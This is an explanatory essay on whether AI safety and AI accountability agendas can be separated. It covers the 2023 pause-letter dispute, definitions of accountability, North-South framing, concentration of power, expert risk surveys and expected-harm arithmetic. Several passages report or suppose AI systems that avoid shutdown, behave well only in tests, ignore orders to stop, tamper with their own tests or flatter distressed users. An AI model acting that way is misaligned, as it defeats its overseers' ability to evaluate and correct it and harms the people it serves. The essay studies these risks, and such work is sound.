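# Can AI Safety and AI Accountability Be Separated? The Argument and the North-South Divide in AI Governance

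## What are the two agendas, and what would it mean to separate them?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company practices through which governments and others try to steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. The people who work on it broadly agree that AI can do serious harm, but disagree about which harms matter most. For most of the past decade, this disagreement has centred on two sets of concerns.

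The frontier-safety agenda covers severe harm from the most capable AI models. Someone may misuse such a model to attack a power grid, the model may cause a serious accident, or people may lose control of a system that outperforms them. The accountability agenda covers harm from AI systems in use, such as a program that wrongly cuts off a family's benefits. It also covers ways to make those responsible explain, repair and stop the harm. Researchers usually call the corresponding academic fields AI safety and AI ethics, although many of the lawyers, trade unionists and campaigners who pursue accountability would not describe their work as ethics.

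The mathematician Häggström (2024) writes in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that the two fields differ mostly in emphasis. Safety researchers ask what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and how to avoid creating a system whose goals conflict with human values. Ethics researchers work on bias, deepfakes, copyright, privacy and AI's energy use.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives a more systematic picture by comparing 3,555 research papers on AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers came from that field's two main conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so most of the safety papers came from earlier peer-reviewed work, safety laboratories and individual researchers. Only the ethics papers dealt with racial disparity, facial recognition or the lack of recourse against an automated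 decision, and only the safety papers dealt with catastrophic risk, hidden "backdoors" in models or agents that repeatedly improve themselves. Ethics researchers proposed involving affected people in design and making institutions more transparent, while safety researchers proposed tracing a model's internal workings, making it unlearn dangerous material or monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

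The fields also share some concerns, including opaque systems, irreproducible results, and weak governance, but they want different things even there. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics researchers mainly treat governance as a way to assign liability, while safety researchers mainly want it to keep systems technically reliable from design to use.

### Where the fields came from

AI safety grew out of philosophy about human extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, and that research on its goals must therefore be done before it is built. Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. A later paper, *Concrete Problems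 in AI Safety*, turned such fears into five engineering problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. The field got some of its money and recruits from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

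AI ethics grew out of critical theory, applied ethics, and science and technology studies, the social study of how technologies are made and used. Its researchers began with evidence that automated decisions reproduce old inequalities, and they looked for places in law and institutions where someone could be held accountable. Roytburg and Miller sum up the contrast by saying that AI safety addresses a problem of control and AI ethics a problem of justice. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, attributes part of the disagreement to rival theories of knowledge. One tradition tests a model as a self-contained predictor, while the other studies it together with the people and institutions around it. The two groups of researchers seldom write papers together.

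### The quarrel of 2023

The disagreement reached the newspapers in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, eventually 31,810 of them, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They warned of "powerful digital minds" that their own creators could not control, and cited in support a 2021 paper, known as "Stochastic Parrots", on the dangers of large language models.

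Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, objected within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harm already under way: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They blamed longtermism, roughly the view that people in the far future deserve the same moral weight as people alive today. They asked for regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' output. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring present harm was "a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

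The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. The pause letter also called for independent audits, certification and liability for harm that AI causes, and Gebru and colleagues endorsed its proposal to watermark synthetic media. Both texts rejected leaving decisions about AI to unelected technology leaders. But Gebru and colleagues did not accept the letter's account of the danger, which placed it in imagined future minds and so, in their view, drew attention away from the companies.

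A second statement, released on 30 May, strengthened the suspicion because company leaders signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 other signatories in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The press release did add that the harms people already experience need attention.

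In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* took the critics' side. It objected that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete for it, which helps technology firms attract investment and resist regulation, and that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that critics of this kind wanted to push a serious question aside or into the distant future. In August, two safety researchers, Brauner and Chan (2023), argued in Time in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that belief in the larger danger gave no reason to keep quiet about present harm.

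The central charge, called the distraction argument, is that attention to future catastrophe takes attention and resources from present harms. Häggström expected to find each side accusing the other, but concluded that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He says his own sympathies lie with safety, and both sides had grievances. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records complaints from ethics researchers that safety advocates had dismissed their concerns as "pet issues". Data could help settle whether the distraction is real, but in 2023 hardly anyone had any.

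### What accountability means

Much of the quarrel was about who should be accountable for AI, but people use the word "accountability" for almost anything good in public life. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models, lists it among the most loosely used ideas in AI governance.

The usual definition of accountability comes from public administration. Bovens set it out in 2007 in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, as a way to establish whether European Union bodies answered to anyone. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation. Bovens insisted on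 the possibility of consequences because without it the actor merely supplies information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress.

Transparency and consultation do not meet this test, though both can be mistaken for accountability. Transparency gives a forum material to work with, but nobody has to read what a company publishes. Consultation happens before a decision and does not end in a judgement. An AI developer that voluntarily publishes a report on its safety tests is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when a forum can compel it to answer questions about the report and impose consequences for bad answers.

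*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) reduces the definition of accountability for AI systems to four things that somebody has to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. Suppose a bank's scoring program refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnicity. The bank or the program's vendor may be accountable for unlawful discrimination, and may have to answer to her, a regulator or a court under a law that requires lenders to give reasons.

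Cooper and colleagues also revisit four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, described in 1996. The loan example shows how each would work. So many people worked on the program that no one seems to have caused the refusal. The vendor calls the fault a bug, as if bugs were unavoidable. The clerk blames the computer. The licence terms let the vendor own the software while disclaiming liability for it.

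The third barrier, the computer as scapegoat, is a reason to read some recent writing carefully. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the actor-and-forum definition to AI itself and finds that in too many cases people cannot question it, discuss its conduct with it or sanction it. This describes fairly well what someone facing an automated decision experiences, but if the machine is treated as the actor, the company behind it can avoid being held accountable. Gebru and colleagues put responsibility on the builders for this reason.

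Accountability can be part of the safety agenda too, because nothing in Bovens's definition limits it to bias or present harm. A government could require a frontier laboratory to explain how it contains its strongest model, and withdraw its permission to train if the explanation was inadequate. But Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, since actors answer after the fact, and after human extinction there would be no forum left to answer to. He allows that it also works through prevention and anticipation, and accountability for the worst frontier risks would have to rely entirely on these.

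### The development agenda, and the labels North and South

A third agenda, development, is often confused with accountability. It is the demand, made mostly by developing countries, for access to AI, the capacity to build it and a share of its benefits. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, describe the motive in Africa as a "catch-up imperative", in which governments short of clinics, schools and electricity hope AI will let them skip stages of development, much as mobile phones let countries skip landlines. Iluobe and Selvan read the AI strategies of thirteen African countries and the African Union, and rated the emphasis on development as high in every one.

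The two agendas have different goals, but they are easy to confuse because supporters of both object to a few companies in a few countries holding most of the power over AI. A government could obtain data centres, cheap models and trained engineers, and its citizens might still have nobody to appeal to when an AI system makes a wrong decision about them. It could also pass a strict liability law and remain entirely dependent on foreign technology. The two goals sometimes conflict, for example when a ministry that wants investment sees regulation as an obstacle.

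Discussions of the development agenda use the terms Global North, for richer, industrialised countries, and Global South, for developing ones. Some writers prefer Global Majority for the latter, because most people live in those countries and the name does not define them by what they lack. None of these labels is exact. Australia is counted in the Global North although it is in the Southern Hemisphere. Singapore and Qatar are richer per head than most of Europe but belong to the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the United Nations. China presents itself as a developing country but is also a leading AI power.

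The labels also hide differences within each group. Iluobe and Selvan judged Morocco's strategy cautious and Senegal's enthusiastic. Gebru and colleagues wanted people such as gig workers and migrants who face automated border controls to be heard, and many of these people live in rich countries.

### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Many writers sort the agendas by time instead, separating near-term harm from long-term risk. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, showed that this distinction combines four others. It can refer to capabilities (today's systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (effects soon or far off), certainty (well understood or speculative), or extremity (harm of any size or only the very large). Each is a matter of degree, and the four need not vary together.

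Conflating them leads to mistakes. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. The survey did not rebut Bostrom's argument, which had never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. A researcher looking for "near-term" or "long-term" problems could also easily overlook the possibility that today's algorithms entrench an injustice whose effect on inequality lasts for generations and proves impossible to reverse. By 2024 Häggström wanted to drop these terms, because estimates of the time until transformative AI had shrunk from decades to, often, less than ten years.

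Bristow and colleagues also object to dividing the field into just two camps, though they accept that the stereotypes have some basis. People close to the safety camp think uncontrollable AI agents will eventually be possible, while those close to the ethics camp consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future, and much else follows from that difference. The safety camp also tends to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the ethics camp gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. But opinions on open models, corporate power and whether intelligence can be measured do not follow this division. Bristow and colleagues list further groups that fit neither stereotype, including security professionals, open-source developers, investors and "the majority world". Accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, oppose both camps,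 and in the book version of his essay, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), Häggström urges the two camps to join forces against them.

Bristow and colleagues argue from essays, open letters and posts, so they cannot tell how many people hold each combination of views. Their point that the two agendas are sets of concerns, and that one person can hold both, still holds without those numbers.

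### Four senses of separability

To ask whether the agendas are separable is to ask at least four things.

One question is whether we can define safety and accountability separately. A face-recognition network that does exactly what its operators want could help them hunt down dissidents. It would pose no problem of control but a severe problem of justice, so the two ideas are distinct. Roytburg and Miller write that a truly safe system must be just, but that is true only if "safe" is already defined to include justice. Many people would define it that way, and Bristow and colleagues point out that biased policing is a matter of safety to the people it affects.

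Another question is whether the harms have different causes, and the answer depends on how far back the explanation goes. When a coding model learns to pass its tests by tampering with them, a safety researcher looks for the cause in the goal its developers set. When a hiring model turns down qualified women because it learned from a firm's past choices, an ethics researcher looks for the cause in the firm's history. Further back, the two harms may share a cause, since both developers may have released their systems too early for fear of a competitor. Bristow and colleagues count competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that both camps recognise.

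The remedies, too, are independent only if applying one neither helps nor hinders the other. A commenter on *More evidence X-risk amplifies action against current AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gave an example where they conflict. Some analysts of extreme risk have wanted only a few companies to build advanced AI, to slow the race between them, but this would concentrate power, which makes present harms worse.

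The last question is whether separate institutions can handle the two agendas without loss. Bristow and colleagues favour some division of labour, with separate teams or departments for different concerns. Iluobe and Selvan give a reason for this when they argue that a national regulator can act on disinformation or biased software, but no single parliament can govern the risks of frontier models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that a clean split would leave nobody responsible for problems that involve both agendas. For example, if one office checks that a model reliably follows the values its developer chose, and another hears complaints about discrimination, neither has the job of asking whose values the developer should have chosen.

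An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Harms with different causes can share a remedy. Cooper and colleagues observe that testing whether a model behaves as expected under unusual or hostile conditions, a common practice in safety research, also serves accountability, because researchers must state what they expect and others can then hold them to it. Different remedies may also be needed for harms that share a cause. Commercial pressure may lie behind both the tampering model and the biased one, but the first needs a better training goal, while the women turned away by the second are owed compensation. Someone who traces both harms to that pressure still has to show that one law would fix them and that one agency should enforce it.

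## Do both kinds of harm come from the same concentration of power?

Many people who want the two camps to work together say that the harms share a cause, and that it lies further back than any one model or dataset. They mean the distribution of ownership, money and power over AI. Their case, the political-economy argument, comes in several forms, but most contain these steps:

1. A few firms and states control the computing power, data and models behind the most capable AI.
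2. These firms and states compete, and the competition rewards speed over care.
3. The people who decide what to build and release bear little of the harm that follows.
4. Outsiders cannot inspect the systems well enough to catch faults or force changes.
5. Therefore AI systems will keep harming people now, and may cause a catastrophe later.

The conclusion does not strictly follow. The premises explain why a dangerous system might reach the public and stay in use, but not what made it dangerous.

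Suppose a company with some of the world's largest data centres runs a chatbot. Two or three rivals want the same users, who tend to come back to a chatbot that agrees with them. The managers therefore release an agreeable model without first studying how it affects people in distress. The chatbot confirms a man's delusions. He and his family suffer the consequences, and unless they sue, neither they nor a regulator can find out what the company knew. This case is hypothetical, but the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by 40 experts who assess the evidence on AI for all UN member states, reports links between sycophancy, in which a chatbot reinforces whatever the user already believes, and several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

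Now suppose the same company is training an agent, a system that can plan and act on its own. A rival is about to release one, so the managers cut the testing short. The agent behaves well in the tests because it can tell them apart from real use. Government experts see only the results that the company sends them and find nothing wrong. After release, the agent ignores an order to stop, or a criminal uses it to attack a hospital network, and most of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the company. The United Nations panel has evidence for some of these steps too. In the laboratory, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and leading models are getting better at recognising tests. But the panel describes no catastrophe that involved every step, so the agent example relies more on inference than the chatbot example does.

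Ownership, competition and secrecy play the same part in both stories. The technical faults are different: the chatbot flatters, and the agent disobeys.

### Who controls computing power, data and models

The evidence for concentration is strong. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms developed 91% of all these models.

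The supply chain is even more concentrated. At several steps, a single company has at least 80% of the world market. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, and NVIDIA in the United States designs the ones that AI developers use. The three largest suppliers of cloud computing hold more than 60% of that market, as do the three largest suppliers of paid access to foundation models, the large general models that other companies build products on.

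The figures on computing power show where the machines are, not who owns or rents them, and they omit any that researchers don't know about. Location still matters, because a government has power over companies on its own territory. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. One company and one government were therefore deciding who in the world could use the model. Officials apparently feared that it would reach people who would misuse it, and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government.

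Control over data is harder to measure. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) argues that because copying information costs almost nothing, competition pushes its price towards zero. A journalist or researcher who produces information can charge little for it, while a company that can gather and process enormous amounts captures most of its value. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to widen this gap, in the extreme until very few organisations, or only one, hold nearly all the capital, information and market power. This prediction comes from theory, and they acknowledge that AI laboratories work against it by training on one another's output, which makes it hard for the leaders to keep what they have gathered to themselves.

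### The race between the laboratories

Concentration alone does not make laboratories careless, because a monopolist could take its time. The argument works only if there are so few laboratories that they escape control, but still enough that they fear their rivals. This makes it awkward to use as a case for breaking them up, since more competitors might mean a faster race.

Most of the evidence that the race reduces care comes from people inside the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the race's intensity will "make it increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", meaning the dangers of AI that acts on its own. He concludes that only legislation can solve the problem. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic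 in September 2026. Coxon said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". Days later, Amodei called on laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing the most advanced AI.

This testimony is useful because insiders see decisions that outsiders don't. But an executive who blames the race also excuses himself, and a resignation statement does not measure how much testing a company skipped. The testimony shows that people at the leading laboratories feel competitive pressure, but it is much weaker evidence of how many faults they would otherwise have caught.

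### What 272 experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, to find out which risks experts consider worst and who is exposed to them. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds, and can revise their ratings after seeing the other experts' ratings and reasons. Sharing reasons clears up disagreements that come from misreading a definition, and anonymity makes it harder for a well-known expert to sway the group.

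The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. The 24 risks ranged from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI that pursues goals its makers never intended. Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm as grave as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

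They did this once on the assumption that governments and organisations would add no new precautions against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest mean severity without new precautions:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new precautions (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
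|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident, while "weapons and cyberattacks" covers only the deliberate use of AI to do harm. The severity scores are too close for their order to mean much.

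Without new precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%. The five come from both the safety and accountability agendas, so these experts saw catastrophe as a concern for both.

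The table lists two premises of the political-economy argument, the race and the concentration of power, as risks in their own right. The experts thought precautions would more than halve the danger from the race but reduce the danger from concentration by less. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens their position further.

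Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how vulnerable seven groups were to each risk, and how responsible each group was for addressing it. The experts judged AI users and other affected people highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible. They assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies, such as governments, regulators and standards organisations. They considered the companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see a moral hazard in this, because developers who take precautions fall behind their competitors while everyone else benefits.

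It is nevertheless normal for the people exposed to a risk to be different from those responsible for it. Airline passengers have more to lose from a crash than the engine's manufacturer does, and they cannot inspect the engine. Flying is still safe because mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the manufacturer strong reasons to take care. Saeri and colleagues make this comparison and add that such mechanisms are new or missing for AI. So the third premise supports the argument only where accountability is weak. In Bovens's terms, a developer may owe many people an explanation, but few forums can demand one and impose consequences.

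Moral hazard also explains some catastrophes better than others. An executive may lose very little if the company's chatbot harms a stranger, but would die with everyone else if its AI caused human extinction. The experts also rated general-purpose developers as moderately to highly vulnerable. For extinction, the bad incentive has to work differently. The winner of the race would keep much of the gain while everybody shared the risk, and a developer who expects a rival to go ahead anyway sees little point in stopping.

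The probabilities are informed opinions, and the way the study recruited experts may have raised them. Saeri and colleagues invited people directly, asked participants to suggest colleagues, approached professional networks and let people nominate themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people invited through the two channels they could track, 163 (20%) took part. People who worry about AI were probably more likely to take part. Participants then rated risks in their own specialities, where they may be most concerned, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some risks had only 34 raters. Europeans and North Americans made up 79% of the sample, so the results are less informative about risks elsewhere.

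The definition of catastrophe matters just as much, because it includes a loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than human extinction. The experts did not estimate the probability of extinction separately. Readers also can't add the 18 probabilities together, because one disaster could count under several headings.

### What outsiders can see

AI companies know much more about their models than anyone else. The United Nations panel found that the companies largely design the methods for evaluating safety, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some developers hold back models that exceed a certain level of risk, but they set that level themselves and nobody outside the company verifies it. AI developers mostly do not face the rigorous independent assessment that drug and aircraft makers do. Most countries, including many rich ones,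 also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

Secrecy is less of a problem with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and examine. This reduces the company's control, but it also lets malicious users remove the safeguards, and the developer can do almost nothing about it afterward. Openness can therefore weaken one premise of the argument while increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse.

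Developers do not fully understand their models either. An inspector with complete access to a laboratory would still have trouble evaluating a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Researchers are developing methods that read a model's internal activity, for instance to check whether it is being honest, but nobody has perfected them. To use these methods on closed models, outside evaluators would also need companies to grant them deeper access.

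### The people who make the argument

Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin (2023), made this case to effective altruists in *We are fighting a shared battle*, published in March 2023, shortly before the pause letter brought the quarrel into the newspapers. He argued that for political purposes it hardly matters whether AI is a "stochastic parrot" or close to superintelligence. In either case, a few companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, were making decisions that affected everyone, without oversight or consent. He also argued that even a stupid system could cause a catastrophe if a government connected it to its nuclear weapons.

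Futerman told safety researchers that their critics had been broadly right about the source of the danger, even if the critics underestimated how bad it could get. He thought the safety camp could offer in return urgency and a readiness to stop dangerous research before it became a product. He wanted a political coalition against the companies' power and did not ask its members to settle their other disagreements.

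The AI Now Institute, which researches the AI industry, comes to the argument from the accountability side. Its report *Artificial Power* (2025) describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". The report treats whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society as a more important question than whether ChatGPT is useful. By its account, researchers discovered around 2012 that existing algorithms improved greatly with more data and computing power. The largest technology firms already had the most of both, so the belief that bigger is better suited them very well. In an early 2026 essay otherwise sceptical of the AI summits, the institute saw a wide global consensus that the industry's unaccountable power was a key challenge of the time.

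But AI Now does not accept the whole conclusion. *Artificial Power* treats artificial general intelligence as a myth that serves the companies claiming to build it. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute highlighted an interview in which its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguished real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". In his article, Franzen likewise worries less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to oppress and kill others. People can agree on who holds power over AI and still disagree about the effects of that power. Futerman thinks that concentrated power creates the risk of catastrophe, while AI Now's researchers think that it produces much of the talk about superhuman AI.

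A cruder version of AI Now's suspicion is that companies talk up the danger to sell their products, distract from present harm or shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. This is a good answer to the charge of conspiracy, but a weaker one to AI Now's broader claim that corporate money shapes what the whole field studies, academics included.

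A coalition of the kind Futerman wanted appeared three years later, with a much wider membership. On 4 March 2026 a group of American organisations published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the coalition's members wrote the text in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The preamble warns of a "race to replace" people that concentrates power "in unaccountable institutions and their machines".

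The 33 principles that follow mix the two agendas. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Others oppose AI monopolies, require companies to test whether chatbots increase suicidal thinking, and make developers legally liable for defects.

According to AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter, helped coordinate the project. Signatories included Steve Bannon, a former strategist to President Trump, the progressive group Public Citizen, trade unions and evangelical leaders. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists known for warning about the loss of human control, also signed, as did Meredith Whittaker, whose criticism of corporate influence on AI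 research AI Now cites in *Artificial Power*.

The organisers also published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, in which 69% wanted a ban on superintelligence until someone proves it safe and 72% wanted AI companies to be legally responsible for harm. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports that, when asked to choose between two visions, 80% preferred one in which humans stay in charge and 10% preferred fast progress with few rules. That margin is less informative than it looks because the popular vision also promised to protect children, privacy and relationships and to hold companies accountable, so a voter who cared about only one of these had reason to choose it.

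The declaration shows that people from both camps, and from well outside them, can sign the same list of demands without agreeing on a cause. A union may have signed to protect jobs, a church to protect families, and Bengio to prevent a catastrophe. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on liability and on keeping AI markets competitive would need more detail. These are among the provisions that bear most directly on corporate power.

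### A public laboratory and a welfare office

Even if a government owned its country's only AI laboratory, had no rivals to fear and published everything the laboratory did, its researchers could still train an agent that cheats on its tasks or resists correction. The United Nations panel warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist yet. Both warnings apply regardless of who owns the agent. A laboratory without rivals could wait until the methods improved, so ownership would affect the chance that anyone released a dangerous agent, but it would not make the agent follow instructions.

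Futerman wrote in his essay that no AI is bound to hurt anyone, because people first have to build it and give it power, and that if they stopped, both kinds of harm would stop too. That is true, just as getting rid of cars would end both crashes and exhaust fumes, but cars still need brakes for one and catalytic converters for the other. Stopping is also not up to the companies alone. A commenter on the essay objected that the United States and China both treat progress in AI as a core national interest.

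The other difficult case involves much simpler technology. In its 2026 essay, the AI Now Institute describes how algorithms that decide who gets welfare in India have locked people out of benefits and other services, with little accountability. The algorithms need neither a frontier model nor one of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. They are part of a wider programme of public digital systems that was supposed to be an alternative to dependence on large technology firms. *Artificial Power* also covers failures by American public bodies, including MyCity, a costly AI project in New York that did not deliver what it promised, and the use of AI in immigration enforcement.

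AI Now's researchers reply that today's chatbots fail in similar ways to the older systems used in banking, hiring and criminal justice, and that similar industry incentives drive both. This is partly convincing, because vendors do sell software to governments, and in India two private companies, Google Pay and the Walmart-owned PhonePe, came to dominate the open payments system that the state had promoted. But a welfare office, which has no competitors to race, may adopt an algorithm to save money or catch fraud, and it would have the same motives if computing power were spread evenly across the world. The argument's other claims fit the welfare office very well, since officials choose the algorithm but other people go hungry when it makes a mistake, and those people often cannot find out why.

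Supporters of the political-economy argument can reply to both objections that a shared cause need not be the only cause. Lax building inspection can lead to both fires and collapses, although a fire also needs a cause such as faulty wiring, and a collapse needs one such as a weak beam. Stricter inspection would reduce both, and the fact that electricians and structural engineers do different jobs is no reason to reject it. Similarly, unaccountable power may contribute to both a wrongful benefit cut and the release of an uncontrollable agent, even though the cut also results from a bad eligibility rule and the release from an unsolved training problem.

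The reply succeeds, but a more modest argument remains. When people can build or use AI without answering to those it affects, both kinds of harm become more likely and last longer. Concentrated computing power makes this worse where the largest laboratories are involved, both in everyday products built on their models and in any catastrophe those models might cause, but it explains little about the welfare office. The technical problem of making a capable agent obey would also remain even if power over AI were perfectly distributed.

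The argument also has to specify whose power it means. If "power" covers any ability to hurt people without being stopped, it lies behind nearly every harm institutions have ever done, and the argument explains nothing particular to AI. The modest version has the advantage that it could turn out to be false. It would be weakened if laboratories under strict outside supervision released faulty systems just as often as those that supervise themselves. The Delphi study cannot settle this, because Saeri and colleagues asked how severe each risk was and who should deal with it, but did not test what causes the harm.

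## What is the case for keeping the two agendas apart?

Someone can accept that unaccountable power worsens both kinds of harm and still oppose merging the agendas. Safety researchers who oppose a merger fear that catastrophe would become just one of many complaints about AI, while accountability researchers who oppose it fear that all the other complaints would be ignored.

### How much worse a catastrophe would be

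The simplest objection from the safety side is that a biased hiring program may wrong thousands of people, but a catastrophe could kill hundreds of millions. Even a small chance of catastrophe could therefore outweigh the certainty of biased hiring. Analysts usually compare such risks by expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability.

For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. The median expert answered 2% by 2100 if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

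Ten per cent of the world's population is about 800 million people. Suppose that AI systems in use, such as faulty medical software, kill 10,000 people a year (an invented figure) for the 75 years to 2100. That makes 750,000 deaths.

| Chance of the catastrophe by 2100 | Expected deaths | Compared with 750,000 deaths from systems in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80,000 | about a ninth |
| 0.1% | 800,000 | about the same |
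| 2% (median expert, slow progress) | 16 million | 21 times as many |
| 10% (median expert, rapid progress) | 80 million | 107 times as many |

The catastrophe is the larger problem if its probability is above 750,000 divided by 800 million, or about 0.09%. Below that, the systems in use are the larger problem. The threshold also depends on the invented figure for annual deaths, and would be about 0.9% if that figure were 100,000.

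Most published estimates are well above 0.09%, but they vary widely and often concern slightly different events. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a survey in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that in an earlier forecasting tournament, AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 3% and people with a strong forecasting record put it at 0.38%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by Yann LeCun, both computer scientists. Someone who agrees with LeCun can do the same calculation and conclude that present harm matters more.

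Critics can also accept the arithmetic and the expert probabilities but dispute the conclusion. A funder needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve, which can't be worked out from the total size of a risk alone. If a research grant lowers the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 1.999%, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If spending the same money on repairing hospital software saves 10,000, the repair is the better buy, even though the catastrophe is the far larger problem. Nobody can measure a change of a thousandth of a percentage point, so the funder has to guess.

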